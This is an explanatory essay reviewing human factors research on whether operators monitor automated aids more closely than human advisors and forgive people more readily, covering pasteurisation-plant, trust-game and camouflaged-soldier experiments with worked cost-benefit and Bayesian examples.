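# Do operators watch automated aids more closely than human advisors, and forgive people more readily?

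## What it means to monitor an advice source, and where the claim comes from

Human factors research studies how people work with machines and with each other in places such as cockpits, control rooms and security checkpoints. Often an operator, the person responsible for the final decision, gets a recommendation from an automated aid or a colleague and has to decide how much to check it. When the advice is wrong, the operator also has to decide what to make of the error. According to one claim from this field, operators watch automated aids more closely than human advisors and forgive people more readily.

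Suppose a detection program marks the X-ray image of a suitcase as clear, an airport screener lets the suitcase through, and a supervisor later finds a knife in it. The following week, a colleague tells her a similar bag is clear and is wrong in the same way. Over the next hundred bags, she might recheck more of the images that the program clears, or she might stop acting on its verdicts. She might also rate the program lower on a questionnaire than before, and that rating might recover within a day or never. She could do any of these without the others, and she could do them for the program but not for the colleague.

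### Monitoring, reliance, trust and forgiveness

Monitoring means looking at or checking what an advice source does. Experimenters can directly record where the operator looks, how long she studies the raw image, how much of the underlying information she opens, and how many tests she runs before accepting a piece of work.

Reliance means acting on the advice or leaving the task to the source. Researchers measure it by how often operators agree with a recommendation or how much of a task they hand over. When the advice is a number, researchers commonly ask operators for an estimate before and after they receive it. An operator who guesses 100, hears 140 and settles on 120 has moved halfway toward the advice. In *Mortal Versus Machine*, a dissertation on human and automated advice, Prahl (2018) points out that many studies call this shift "trust", although the main theories treat trust as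 a state of mind.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Later work on automation has widely adopted this definition, and researchers usually measure trust with rating scales. Trust affects reliance but does not fully determine it. Lee and See give the example of operators who trust an aid and intend to use it, but lack the time to engage it or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves.

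Forgiveness is a small or short-lived loss of trust or reliance after a source has erred. Assessing it requires measurements before and after the error, and the result can depend on whether one measures trust or reliance. Madhavan (2005), in *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization*, ran a luggage-screening experiment in which errors cut reliance on "expert" automation well below reliance on "expert" humans, yet participants' trust ratings afterwards were still higher for the automation.

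Operators can also check automation often even when they trust it, or rarely check it when they don't. Trust and monitoring are usually expected to move in opposite directions, and Lee and See note that operators may look less often at automation they trust highly, so their trust keeps growing even when it occasionally fails. Airline pilots, however, combine high trust with frequent checks. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*, the flight management system of a Boeing 787 computes solutions far more accurately than a human can, but pilots must still evaluate each solution and either stop the automation or let it continue. Ross (2008) gives an example of low trust with hardly any checks in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, retelling the story of a prisoner who deliberately set off a motion detector while escaping. The guards had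 heard so many false alarms from it that they responded slowly, and he got away.

Drzakowski (2005) built the distinction into an experiment. In a simulated airport checkpoint, 253 undergraduates looked for guns and knives in X-ray images and faced two decisions, whether to use an automatic screener and whether to monitor it for errors. Trust in the screener had positive effects on both, which is odd if trust simply takes the place of checking. (Perhaps those who used it more also had more to check.)

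Many studies could not detect such a pattern because of how they score behaviour. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, review the measures in use and find that researchers treat following advice, delegating decisions and reducing oversight all as signs of trust. An experimenter who counts reduced oversight as trust cannot record a pilot as both trusting the advice and checking it.

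### When a check is worth its cost

How much monitoring is the right amount? A simple benchmark helps. Let q be the chance that the advice is wrong, d the chance that a check catches the error, L the loss from an uncaught error and c the cost of checking. An operator who does not check expects to lose q × L. One who does check pays c for certain, and still loses q × (1 − d) × L on average through errors that slip past. Checking therefore pays when

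q × d × L > c.

Suppose a check catches 80% of errors, an uncaught error costs 100 and a check costs 10. For a source that is wrong 5% of the time, the left-hand side is 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4, which is less than 10, so the operator should not check. For a source that is wrong 20% of the time, it is 16, so the operator should check. The threshold is an error rate of 12.5%. If an uncaught error costs 1,000 instead, the threshold falls to 1.25%. By this reasoning, the pilots' habit of checking a system they trust makes sense.

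Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, derive an expression of the same form for a worker who can hand a task to an AI system. Their "verification surplus" is the chance that the AI errs, times the chance that the worker detects the error, times the value of correcting it, minus the effort of verifying. The value of correcting an error depends on redoing the task, which takes effort and may fail. In their example, a success gains the worker 8, a failure loses 6, and the worker succeeds on 75% of attempts, so a second attempt is worth (8 + 6) × 0.75 = 10.5, minus the effort it takes. L is therefore best read as what catching an error saves, which may be less than the full damage, and may be nothing if the check only detects the error. McBride, Rogers and Fisk, in *Understanding human management of automation errors*, similarly divide the handling of an automation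 error into detecting, understanding and correcting it.

Huang and colleagues also show that very small differences in the ability to catch errors can move a rational worker from verifying everything to verifying nothing, so an operator who never checks is not necessarily careless or especially trusting.

The benchmark takes q as known, but operators have to learn it, partly by checking. *Most people don't trust automation*, from Dalhousie University, suggests that people who start out with a very faulty aid soon stop considering its recommendations and then have no way of noticing that it has improved. Its participants got no direct feedback on performance, so those who stopped checking could no longer learn about the aid. Early checks can therefore be worth more than the inequality implies.

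Misuse is when operators rely on an aid they should not rely on. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. Disuse is when operators fail to rely on an aid they should rely on, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

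Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) say it occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It can lead an operator to miss a problem the aid did not flag, or to follow a recommendation that other evidence contradicts.

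Calling someone complacent assumes a standard for how much they should have checked, and the standards differ. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. In that model, the best rate of looking at the automation doesn't depend on its reliability, whereas reliability matters a great deal in the inequality above. The inequality is better suited to deciding whether to double-check a single verdict, which is a different problem from watching a continuous process while doing other things.

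### The 2007 review

The comparison behind the claim comes from Madhavan and Wiegmann's (2007) review article, *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust*, in *Theoretical Issues in Ergonomics Science*. They started from the finding that people apply social norms to "intelligent" machines, and asked how people respond differently to machines and to other people. They proposed a framework for how trust develops in each case and recommended giving automated aids features that would lead people to respond to them as they do to one another.

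*Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* (2021) cites Madhavan and Wiegmann's review for the view that trust between people rests on integrity, ability and benevolence. A machine has no intentions of its own, so trust in it rests mainly on its perceived capability. This may help explain why people would forgive a colleague more readily than a program. A mistake needn't cast doubt on the colleague's honesty or goodwill, but it weakens the main reason for trusting the program.

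The other point is about expectations. Prahl says people expect machines to be rigid, reliable and consistent, and humans to be adaptable but prone to errors of judgement. The "perfect automation schema" is researchers' term for the belief that machines hardly ever err, together with the sharp loss of trust once one does. Prahl connects it with expectancy violations theory, from communication research, which holds that people think more about an event that contradicts their expectations than one that confirms them, and give it more weight in later judgements. A machine's mistake would then stand out, while a person's would seem normal. This is a claim about attention to errors, and it doesn't assume that the operator was looking for them.

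Most of the evidence that Prahl reports comes from experiments in which people received repeated advice from a human or an automated source. People tended to use the automated advice more at first, especially when the experimenters described both sources as experts, but to reduce their use of it more sharply after it proved bad. When the two sources were equally reliable, trust in the automated one also fell faster as reliability declined. A few studies instead found that people initially mistrusted automation. Prahl notes that participants in those studies knew nothing about the expertise of either source, which may explain the difference.

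The results on forgiveness are also mixed. In Ross's study, participants worked through a simulated search of an office building, with recommendations from two teammates they believed to be humans or robots. After an obvious error, participants were less likely to agree with the next recommendation if it came from a human than if it came from a robot. This result, which measures reliance, directly contradicts the claim that operators forgive people more readily. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2024), in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, also describe more recent findings as contradictory.

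There is even less support for the claim that operators monitor machines more closely. The abstract of the 2007 review presents trust as an influence on reliance and does not mention monitoring, and the experiments in Prahl's account are about trust and the use of advice. Even if errors lower trust in machines more than trust in people, closer monitoring follows only if operators check a source more when they trust it less. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* (2023) offers some support for this, citing research in which people who trusted automation less intervened sooner. But the prison guards did not trust their alarm, and they did not hurry to check it. Testing whether operators watch machines more closely requires experiments that record monitoring.

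### Why expected error rates do not explain the claim

Suppose an operator does hold these expectations, and thinks the program is wrong on 5% of bags and her colleague on 20%. With the numbers used above, she should check the colleague and leave the program alone. An operator who expects machines to err less should watch the *person* more. The claim is that operators watch machines more, so it needs some explanation beyond the error rates they expect at the start.

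She may draw different lessons from the same mistake. Suppose she believes that 19 programs in 20 are sound and err on 1% of bags, while the twentieth is faulty and errs on half of them. Before any error, she expects an error rate of about 3.5%, so a check is worth 2.8, far below its cost of 10. A single error makes it likely (about 72%) that she has the faulty program. She now expects an error rate of 36.5%, and a check is worth about 29. She thinks her colleague errs on 10% of bags, like anyone else, so she learns nothing new from one more error. Checking the colleague is worth 8 both before and after it. She therefore watches the machine and forgives the person, even though her calculation is unbiased.

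Responsibility might also matter. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), in *The dynamics of trust*, compared human and automated partners in a simulated process plant. Lee and See take that work to suggest that operators may feel ultimately responsible when their partner is a machine, but see responsibility as shared when the partner is a person. In the benchmark, this raises L for the machine. But if the person errs four times as often, an uncaught error must feel more than four times as bad with the machine before checking the machine becomes the better use of time.

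The cost of checking, c, may also differ between people and programs. Lee and See observe that trust between people is symmetrical, in that each person is aware of the other's behaviour and cares how the other sees them. A colleague can notice that someone is rechecking her bags, and may resent it. Checking a program involves no such awkwardness, so c is probably lower.

These explanations make different predictions about when the extra watching begins. If operators watch machines more because of what an error seems to reveal, it should begin only after the first mistake. If the reason is responsibility or embarrassment, it should begin with the first bag.

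## A process plant shared with a person or an automatic controller

Several early experiments on trust in automation had people run a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. The operator can leave part of the work to a partner and take it back at any moment, so experimenters can track how much the operator relies on the partner over time. They can also tell some operators that the partner is a machine and others that it is a person.

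### Running the plant

In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Lee (2020) rebuilt the plant from experiments that Muir and Moray ran in the 1980s and published in 1996. (Lee and See is by a different Lee.) Raw milk flows into a main vat, and a pump sends it on to a heater. A three-way valve then sorts the milk by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 °C goes to the output vat, hotter milk is burned and goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the main vat for another pass. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible without letting the main vat run dry, which would shut down the plant.

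The operator always sets the heater's steam herself, but she can either type in the pump's flow rate in manual mode or switch to automatic mode, where a controller matches the flow to the incoming milk. Reliance is the share of time she leaves the pump in automatic mode. Relying on the controller goes further than following advice, because the controller acts without waiting for her approval.

Experimenters can introduce faults into the pump itself or into the display that shows its flow rate. In Lee's version, a faulty pump either delivered 10% more than the operator requested or varied at random around the request. An operator who has noticed the constant 10% error and wants 20 litres a second can ask for 18.2. She can't correct for the random error this way, even when it is smaller.

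### Trust after a fault

Lee and Moray published experiments of this kind in the early 1990s. As Lee and See summarise them, trust fell after a temporary fault and then recovered gradually, though not fully. When the fault was permanent, trust fell until operators understood it and learned to accommodate it. Lee and Moray described these changes with a first-order differential equation. In its simplest form, if a fault leaves trust D₀ points below its usual level, the shortfall after time t is

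D(t) = D₀ × e^(−t/τ),

where τ sets how slowly trust returns. If the shortfall is 4 points at first and τ is three runs of the plant, about 1.5 points remain after three runs and 0.5 after six. Equations of this type accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. They also give a more precise meaning to forgiveness: if operators forgive people more readily than machines, D₀ or τ should be smaller for people.

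Muir and Moray reported that any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly reduced trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. This loss of trust may be reasonable. In the benchmark from the previous section, catching a harmless error saves nothing, so L is zero, but the error can still raise q, the chance that the source is wrong, because a pump that misbehaves harmlessly may later do damage. According to Lee and See, a small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large constant one.

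Muir and Moray also found that distrust of one function of a component spread to its other functions, but not to independent components. People judge machines by their worst behaviour, but Lee and See point out that bad experiences also outweigh good ones in trust between people.

The size of these effects may have changed since the 1980s. Lee's replication had twelve participants, but three crashed the plant, leaving nine to analyse. Random errors in the display lowered average trust from 83 to 75 on a 100-point scale, but faults in the pump had no significant overall effect. Three of the twelve noticed no errors, and the others could not tell pump errors from display errors. Participants left the pump in automatic mode 64% of the time, compared with 12% in the original study. Lee suggests that automation had become more familiar, or that participants lacked confidence in their manual control.

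The replication also failed to confirm Muir and Moray's finding that trust in a machine starts as faith and is only later based on its dependability and predictability. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, took that failure as a reason for further replications. The dispute is about how trust grows and doesn't settle whether harmless faults reduce it.

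### The same controller described as a person

None of these experiments had a human partner. In *The dynamics of trust*, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan let some operators hand the pump to an automatic controller and others hand it to what they thought was another operator. The same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases, so the partners differed only in what the operators believed about them. In most comparisons outside the laboratory, people and machines also make different mistakes, which makes the effect of those beliefs hard to isolate.

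Trust developed similarly for both partners. Lee and See report that when the partner's performance declined, trust dropped quickly whether operators believed they were working with a machine or a person. On this measure, operators showed no obvious forgiveness toward the human partner.

In the first experiment, operators handed over more of the work to either partner when they trusted that partner more, but the same change in trust went with a smaller change in reliance when the partner was human. One possible reason is the sense of shared responsibility described in the previous section, which may leave operators under less pressure to step in when their trust falls. It is also possible that operators found it harder to rate an unseen stranger than a controller. Their ratings of the human would then contain more noise, which alone would weaken the relationship between trust and reliance.

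In the second experiment, reliance also depended on how trustworthy operators thought they appeared to their partner. This was crucial to how they divided the work with a human partner, but not with automation. Operators who thought they appeared less trustworthy to a human partner delegated more.

Operators who expected a poor opinion from a colleague may have given him more to do because they thought that he would object if they took the pump back, or that they had no standing to correct him. Low self-confidence could also explain it, since Lee and Moray had found that less confident operators relied more on automatic control. But then operators' sense of how they appeared should also have predicted reliance on the automatic controller, at least to the extent that it reflected their confidence. The difference between partners suggests that having a partner who could judge them mattered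 in its own right. Lewandowsky and colleagues concluded that people would work together better if they had a more accurate idea of how others see them.

### Forgiveness without a kinder judgement

These two results could make operators seem to forgive a person when they have judged the error just as harshly. Let R be the percentage of time that an operator leaves the pump to her partner, T her trust in the partner, and S how trustworthy she thinks she appears, with T and S on scales from 0 to 10. Suppose that

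R = 10T for the automatic controller, and

R = 40 + 5T + 4(7 − S) for the human partner.

The numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern in the experiments, in which trust has a weaker effect with the human than with the automatic controller, and S matters only with the human. If T is 8 and S is 7, the operator leaves the pump to the partner 80% of the time, whether the partner is a person or the controller.

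Now the partner makes a serious error, and her trust falls from 8 to 4 in both cases. Her reliance falls to 40% on the controller but only to 60% on the human. Perhaps she then takes over the pump, wastes some milk, and assumes that her colleague has noticed. If S drops to 4, she hands more work back to him, and R rises to 72%. An experimenter who recorded only reliance would conclude that she had largely forgiven the person and not the machine, even though her trust in both had fallen equally.

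An operator's concern about how she looks to her colleague can also make her rely on him less. If she runs the pump well and S rises to 9, her reliance on him falls to 52%. If S had a heavier weight, she could rely on him less than on the controller. The second experiment alone is therefore not enough to predict that operators will treat people more leniently. Whether they do depends on how the error and the operator's later actions change her idea of how she looks to her partner.

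The difference in reliance might later lead to a difference in trust. An operator who has switched the pump to manual can't see how well the automatic controller would have run it, which Lee and See suggest is one reason trust does not fully recover. If she leaves more of the work to her colleague, she also sees more of his good performance after the error. Her trust in him could then recover faster, even if it had fallen as far as her trust in the controller. The results above show no sign of this, since trust developed similarly for both partners.

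### A trust game with a person or a robot

A later experiment replaced the plant with a game played for real money. *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* (Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, 2022) reports results from 44 participants, who each acted as a banker with $50. In every round the banker lent between $1 and $13 to a "runner", who earned money by collecting boxes in a virtual maze and decided how much to return. The runner was either a person working for the experimenters or a NAO, a small humanoid robot. In both cases participants actually saw runs that the experimenters had recorded in advance.

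The runner let the banker down in the third and fourth of five rounds. Some participants saw it run into buildings and search areas without boxes. For others, it performed well but returned less than it had promised, or mostly collected boxes whose earnings it did not have to share. The banker got the same amount back in each case, so only the apparent reason for the loss differed.

After each round, participants rated the runner's ability, benevolence and integrity. The ratings fell after the violations and partly recovered when the runner behaved better in the last round. Partner type did not significantly affect the ratings overall (p = 0.51) or how they changed over the rounds (p = 0.92). An earlier trust game by the same group also found no effect of partner type.

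The loans, however, were similar for both partners before the violations and larger for the robot than for the person afterwards. This is the opposite of what we would expect if operators forgave people more readily, and of the pattern in the invented example. One possible explanation is that a banker has no job to take over and can only lend or withhold money, so she has less reason to worry about whether her partner thinks her competent.

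The apparent reason for a failure may also matter. After poor performance, participants rated the robot's integrity lower than the person's, but after a broken promise they rated the person's lower. This pattern fell just short of statistical significance, and the loans showed no reliable difference between the types of violation. Alarcon and colleagues suggest that people expect robots to perform without errors but don't think them capable of betrayal. If so, operators might more readily forgive mistakes by a colleague and apparent dishonesty by a machine.

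Alarcon and colleagues say that their sample was too small. There were only about seven people for each of the six combinations of partner and violation, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in the ratings. The setting also favoured the robot in one way, because it sat near the participant, moving and talking, while the human partner left for another room. Participants may also have wondered why a robot would want the money. An experiment by de Visser and colleagues does support the claim about forgiveness. In their number-guessing task, as Alarcon and colleagues describe it, trust fell as the adviser became less reliable, but it fell less when the adviser was more humanlike.

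### Trust and monitoring

The comparisons of human and machine partners in the plant and the trust game measured ratings and reliance, but not gaze or checks. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored the automation less when they trusted it more, but their experiments had no human partner.

If trust affects checking in the same way when the partner is human, the equally quick drops in trust in Lewandowsky and colleagues' plant should have led operators to check both partners more, by about the same amount. But checking, like reliance, may respond less strongly to trust when the partner is human. Operators would then increase their checks more for the machine, as the claim says, without judging its error more severely than the person's.

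Records of who controlled the pump don't show which of these possibilities is correct. An operator who takes back control no longer has a partner's work to check, so less reliance may mean less monitoring. An operator who leaves the partner in control may be following every change in the flow rate, or may have stopped looking and could miss the next failure.

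## Finding camouflaged soldiers with help from a program or a person

In the pasteurisation plant, operators' trust fell about as quickly after a person's poor performance as after a machine's. People may forgive a colleague because they never expected him to be perfect, so it helps to know what they expect of a person and a machine before either makes a mistake. In the late 1990s, the psychologist Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues asked students about these expectations in a series of experiments on spotting soldiers in photographs. The term "perfect automation schema" comes from their work.

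### The slides and the two aids

In the task described in *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), students looked at about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma. About half the slides showed one soldier in camouflage, who was sometimes easy to see and sometimes very hard, and the rest showed only terrain. After seeing each slide for about three quarters of a second, students decided whether a soldier was there and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. The experimenters told students that missing a soldier and reporting one who wasn't there were equally serious errors.

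An aid also gave a verdict on each slide. For some students, the aid was a "contrast detector", a computer routine that supposedly scanned the photograph for contrasts suggesting a human being. It displayed "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. Other students received a previous participant's decisions instead. The instructions warned both groups that their aid was not perfect.

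These experiments measured expectations, trust and reliance, but not monitoring. Students had little chance to monitor, because the slide disappeared so quickly that a student who doubted a verdict couldn't look again. She could only compare the verdict with what she remembered seeing, so in the benchmark from the first section, d (the chance that a check catches an error) was close to zero. In a task like this, an operator who loses trust in an aid can do little except disregard it.

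### A better opinion of the machine, and less use of it

Before starting, students estimated how many errors their aid would make on the next 200 slides. The average estimate was 14.19 for the contrast detector and 46.17 for the previous participant, compared with about 100 for random guessing. Students therefore expected the machine to be right about 93% of the time and the person about 77%. Dzindolet and colleagues call this a "bias toward automation". It is a belief about accuracy and differs from automation bias.

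Despite these expectations, students showed more disuse of automated aids than of human ones, Dzindolet and her co-authors reported in a 2002 article in *Human Factors*. The students had nevertheless said that they favoured the automated aids.

They were also reluctant to rely on any aid. In some of the experiments, students gave their own answer to each slide before seeing the aid's. After the last slide, some learned how many errors they and the aid had made. The students then chose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the aid's, at $0.50 in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision on ten randomly chosen slides. Even among students who had learned that the aid was far more accurate, 81% chose their own. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, cited by Dzindolet and colleagues, 67% of students ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

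Students lost little money by choosing themselves. A student who is right on 80% of slides and turns down an aid that is right on 90% loses one correct answer in ten on average, or 50 cents. But most of these students had just seen the scores, so a mistaken idea of the aid's accuracy probably doesn't explain their choice. In *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002) distinguish "appraisal errors", in which operators misjudge how useful an option is, from "action errors", in which they knowingly pick the worse one. If they believed the scores, many of the 81% were probably making action errors.

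People resist human advice too. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues found high disuse of both advisors when participants in an X-ray screening task received simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. A general preference for one's own judgement therefore explains much of the disuse in the soldier task, but not why students who thought better of the machine would disuse it more than the person.

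### How one obvious error could end the trust

The perfect automation schema is meant to explain the difference. Suppose a student expects the detector to make hardly any mistakes. On an easy slide, she sees the soldier at once, but the detector displays "absent". She can't excuse the mistake by the difficulty of the slide, and it contradicts her idea of what machines are like. So she notices the error, remembers it, and concludes that the detector doesn't work. If the previous participant had missed the same soldier, she might have thought him careless, but she expected him to miss some.

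Easy slides matter here because a participant can be sure when the detector is wrong on them. (Whether easy errors do more damage than hard ones is a separate research question.) On harder slides, she may blame the detector for her own mistakes. Suppose she is right on 80% of the 200 slides and the detector on 90%, with independent errors. They will disagree on 52 slides, of which the detector is right on 36 and she is right on 16. If nobody tells her the correct answers and she always trusts her own, she will count all 52 as detector errors and put its accuracy at 74%.

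If this happens, students should make better use of an aid when they see its overall score but not its individual mistakes. Later studies by Dzindolet's group support this. When the experimenters hid the aid's errors and gave students feedback on its performance, students relied on it appropriately. Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce had already found in 2000 that disuse fell when students got feedback on the detector's superior performance, whether after each slide or at the end.

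Miscounting alone can't explain why students would judge a machine and a person differently, though. A student who trusts her own eyes will also mistake a previous participant's correct answers for errors whenever she disagrees with them. To think less of the machine than of the person, she has to draw a different conclusion from the same apparent error.

### A worked example

The following illustrative calculation has the same form as the example of sound and faulty programs in the first section. It starts from roughly the expectations students reported, 93% for the machine and 77% for the person, but the other numbers are invented.

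Suppose the student thinks there is an 85% chance that the detector is sound, in which case it is right on 99% of slides, and a 15% chance that it is broken and right on only 60%. Before any error, she expects it to be right on

0.85 × 0.99 + 0.15 × 0.60 ≈ 93%

of slides. Then she sees it make a mistake. A sound detector errs on 1% of slides and a broken one on 40%, so by Bayes' rule the chance that it is broken becomes

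(0.15 × 0.40) / (0.15 × 0.40 + 0.85 × 0.01) ≈ 88%.

Her expected reliability for the detector is now

0.12 × 0.99 + 0.88 × 0.60 ≈ 65%.

She thinks of people, by contrast, as more or less skilled rather than as either working or broken. Suppose she holds her expectation of 77% as firmly as if she had watched him judge 20 slides and get 15.4 of them right. If he gets the next slide wrong, her estimate falls to 15.4 / 21, or about 73%. She preferred the machine by 16 percentage points before the error, and now she prefers the person by 8.

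What happens if she expects just as much of the machine, but doesn't believe that an error reveals a broken one? Give her expectation of 93% the same weight of 20 slides. After one error it falls to 18.6 / 21, or about 89%, which is still far above her estimate for the person. More errors don't change the order either. As long as both sources have the same record from then on, the machine stays ahead, because it began with more correct answers out of the same number of slides. A high expectation is therefore not enough to produce the reversal when she holds it as firmly as her expectation of the person. She also needs to believe that one error can reveal a broken machine. (If her high expectation were only worth three slides, one error would be enough to put the machine behind. But then she would hardly have a fixed idea of what machines are like.)

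The calculation also poses a problem for the schema. A belief that machines are either sound or broken makes trust collapse quickly but also recover quickly, since every correct verdict is evidence that the machine is sound. If both sources get the next four slides right, the student expects 80% accuracy from the machine and 78% from the person, so she prefers the machine again. After seven correct verdicts in a row, her estimate for the machine is back to 92%. Over a long session, she should come to trust a detector that is right nine times out of ten.

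So if the distrust lasts, something else must be sustaining it. She may give the machine too little credit when it is right, or may have stopped paying attention to its answers. She may also fail to recognise its successes, as on the 36 slides where it is right and she thinks it is wrong. Feedback would help with that last problem, but not necessarily with the others.

### High expectations or all-or-none thinking?

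Questionnaires can measure the two beliefs in the example separately. In *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, Huber, Lee and colleagues (2015) wrote one scale for high expectations of automation and another for "all-or-none thinking" about how it performs. In two studies, participants filled in both scales, worked with imperfect automated aids and reported their trust. Those who scored higher on all-or-none thinking tended to lose more trust after the aid's errors, but those with higher expectations did not. The two scales were only weakly related, so expecting a lot from machines and giving up on them after a mistake seem to be largely separate traits.

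This fits the worked example well, although the measure has had problems. Gibson, Capiola and colleagues found that the items within each of the original scales did not agree well enough with one another, so they developed a new version. Its scores were more consistent, but it predicted how trustworthy people found a system, whether they intended to rely on it and whether they endorsed its use only about as well as the old one. Gibson and colleagues also include low forgiveness after a failure in their definition of the schema. This nearly assumes the result that the schema should explain, because someone with low forgiveness will lose a lot of trust after an error whatever the reason. A belief that errors reveal which machines are faulty is more informative, because researchers can ask about it before the machine makes an error.

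High expectations may still matter in some tasks. In *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014), 225 participants searched 200 X-ray images of luggage for weapons with an automated aid whose reliability varied. Participants who expected automation to be trustworthy responded more strongly to changes in its reliability, which seems to conflict with the questionnaire results. But they responded more strongly to improvements as well as declines. They were better at adjusting their trust, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people with high expectations permanently reject a machine after one mistake.

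The same experiment changed what participants believed caused the aid's errors, and the difference between people with high and low expectations disappeared. The researchers concluded that tracing errors to a cause outside the automation could help operators recognize when the automation is more or less reliable. In the worked example, a mistake with an outside cause is weak evidence that the detector is broken.

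*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies using the soldier task. Students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing it err, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Explaining why the aid might err prevented this distrust and made students trust and rely on the aid more, even when this was unwarranted.

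The example suggests why an explanation would help good and bad aids alike. Suppose the experimenter tells the student that shadows can look like people, and she decides that even a sound detector will be wrong on 10% of slides. She then starts out expecting the detector to be right on about 86% of slides, lower than before. But one error raises her estimate of the chance that it is broken only from 15% to 41%, and she still expects it to be right on 78% of slides, more than the 73% she expects from the person. The drawback is that she will take longer to find out if the detector really is broken, because she now thinks a broken detector is only four times as likely to make an error as a sound one, rather than 40 times.

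People may forgive a colleague partly because they can easily think of excuses for him, such as that he blinked or was tired after 150 slides. They may know too little about a contrast detector to think of any for it. If so, the difference in forgiveness would shrink once operators understood how the machine fails, and it might be smaller in experienced operators than in students who first used the machine that afternoon. Rieger and colleagues note that the schema itself is also in dispute.

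### Advice before or after the operator's own judgement

Students underused the detector when its verdicts came after their own answers, but tended to rely on it too much when they saw its verdict first. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* describes an experiment of the second kind, in which 91 students judged 226 slides with or without an aid. The aid was right about 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, and the experimenters told students which. The students' error rate was .27 on slides where the aid was wrong and .13 on slides where it was right. The researchers called the former errors misuse and the latter disuse, and they found more misuse than disuse at every level of reliability.

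Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the difference to automation bias. If the word "absent" is already on the screen, a student can accept it without the effort of deciding what she saw. If she has to answer first, she can't take this shortcut, and the aid's decision can only confirm or contradict her answer. Dzindolet and colleagues expected a human aid's decisions to offer the same shortcut, so the effect of timing doesn't clearly show a difference between machines and people.

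But the two sets of experiments differed in more than timing. The researchers measured reliance slide by slide, from the students' errors, when advice came first, but when it came last they used a single decision about whose answers would earn the coupons. By then students had finished the task and could not save any effort by choosing the detector. A student might well rely on the detector during the task and still want to be paid for her own answers. Dzindolet and colleagues describe the comparison as indirect evidence. A better test would vary only the timing. For example, one group could see the detector's verdicts before answering, while another saw them afterward and could revise its answers, and the researchers could then compare the groups' final accuracy.

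The word "misuse" also needs some care. Anyone who makes sensible use of good advice will err more often when the advice is wrong. A student who always copied the 90% aid would err on every slide where it was wrong and on none where it was right. By the measure above, she would look like an extreme case of misuse, yet she would make errors on only 10% of slides. Now suppose that students with this aid had the average error rates of .27 and .13. They would err on

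0.10 × 0.27 + 0.90 × 0.13 ≈ 14%

of slides, so they would have done better by copying. With the 60% aid, the same rates give about 19%, far better than the 40% that copying would produce. The calculation is rough, because the two rates are averages over all three aids, and the researchers derived them from signal detection theory instead of simply counting wrong answers. It does suggest that students can follow an aid into some errors and still make too little use of it overall.

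*Leaving money on the table* (2025), a more recent study of diagnostic aids, supports the same conclusion. It starts from the finding that people usually perform below the best level they could reach with such aids because they tend to underuse them. In an experiment with 127 participants, people used the aids less efficiently as the aids became more useful. This suggests that making an aid more accurate may not be enough to get operators to rely on it properly.

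Whether operators see an aid's advice before or after forming their own view could greatly affect how closely they monitor it. Those who see the advice first have no view of their own to compare it with, and may not look for anything else. In a study by Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), cited by Dzindolet and colleagues, many pilots who received a poor flight plan from an automated aid explored fewer alternatives on screen than pilots who received no plan. This study comes closer to measuring monitoring than the soldier task does, because it recorded what the pilots looked into before deciding. It doesn't show whether they would have explored more if a dispatcher had given them the same poor plan.

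### Fairness and rivalry

After choosing whose answers would earn the coupons, students explained their choice in writing. In one experiment, 23% said they trusted the aid less than themselves. Among students who had learned that they and the aid made about the same number of errors, 71% pointed out that relying on the aid would not earn them more. That is a good reason to be indifferent, but not to prefer their own answers. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that choosing one's own answers gives a feeling of control.

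Others felt a moral obligation to rely on themselves. One student wrote that being paid for her own performance seemed more "fair". Of the students with a human aid, 24 (43.64%) gave reasons of this kind, compared with 9 (16.67%) of those with an automated aid, a statistically significant difference (p < .01). Presumably students felt it was wrong to collect coupons for another student's work, but minded less with the contrast detector because nobody had earned its correct answers.

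A student who turns down a human aid for this reason may still think he is very accurate, so an experimenter who looked only at her choice would wrongly conclude that she distrusted him. Fairness can't explain why students disused the machine more than the person, because it discourages use of the person. If it affected those results at all, it probably made the difference smaller. In the pasteurisation plant, social concerns had the opposite effect, as operators who thought they seemed less trustworthy to a human partner left more of the work to him. The effect of such concerns therefore seems to depend on what relying on a person means in the situation. In the plant it may have been a courtesy to a colleague, while in the coupon experiment it meant taking credit for his work.

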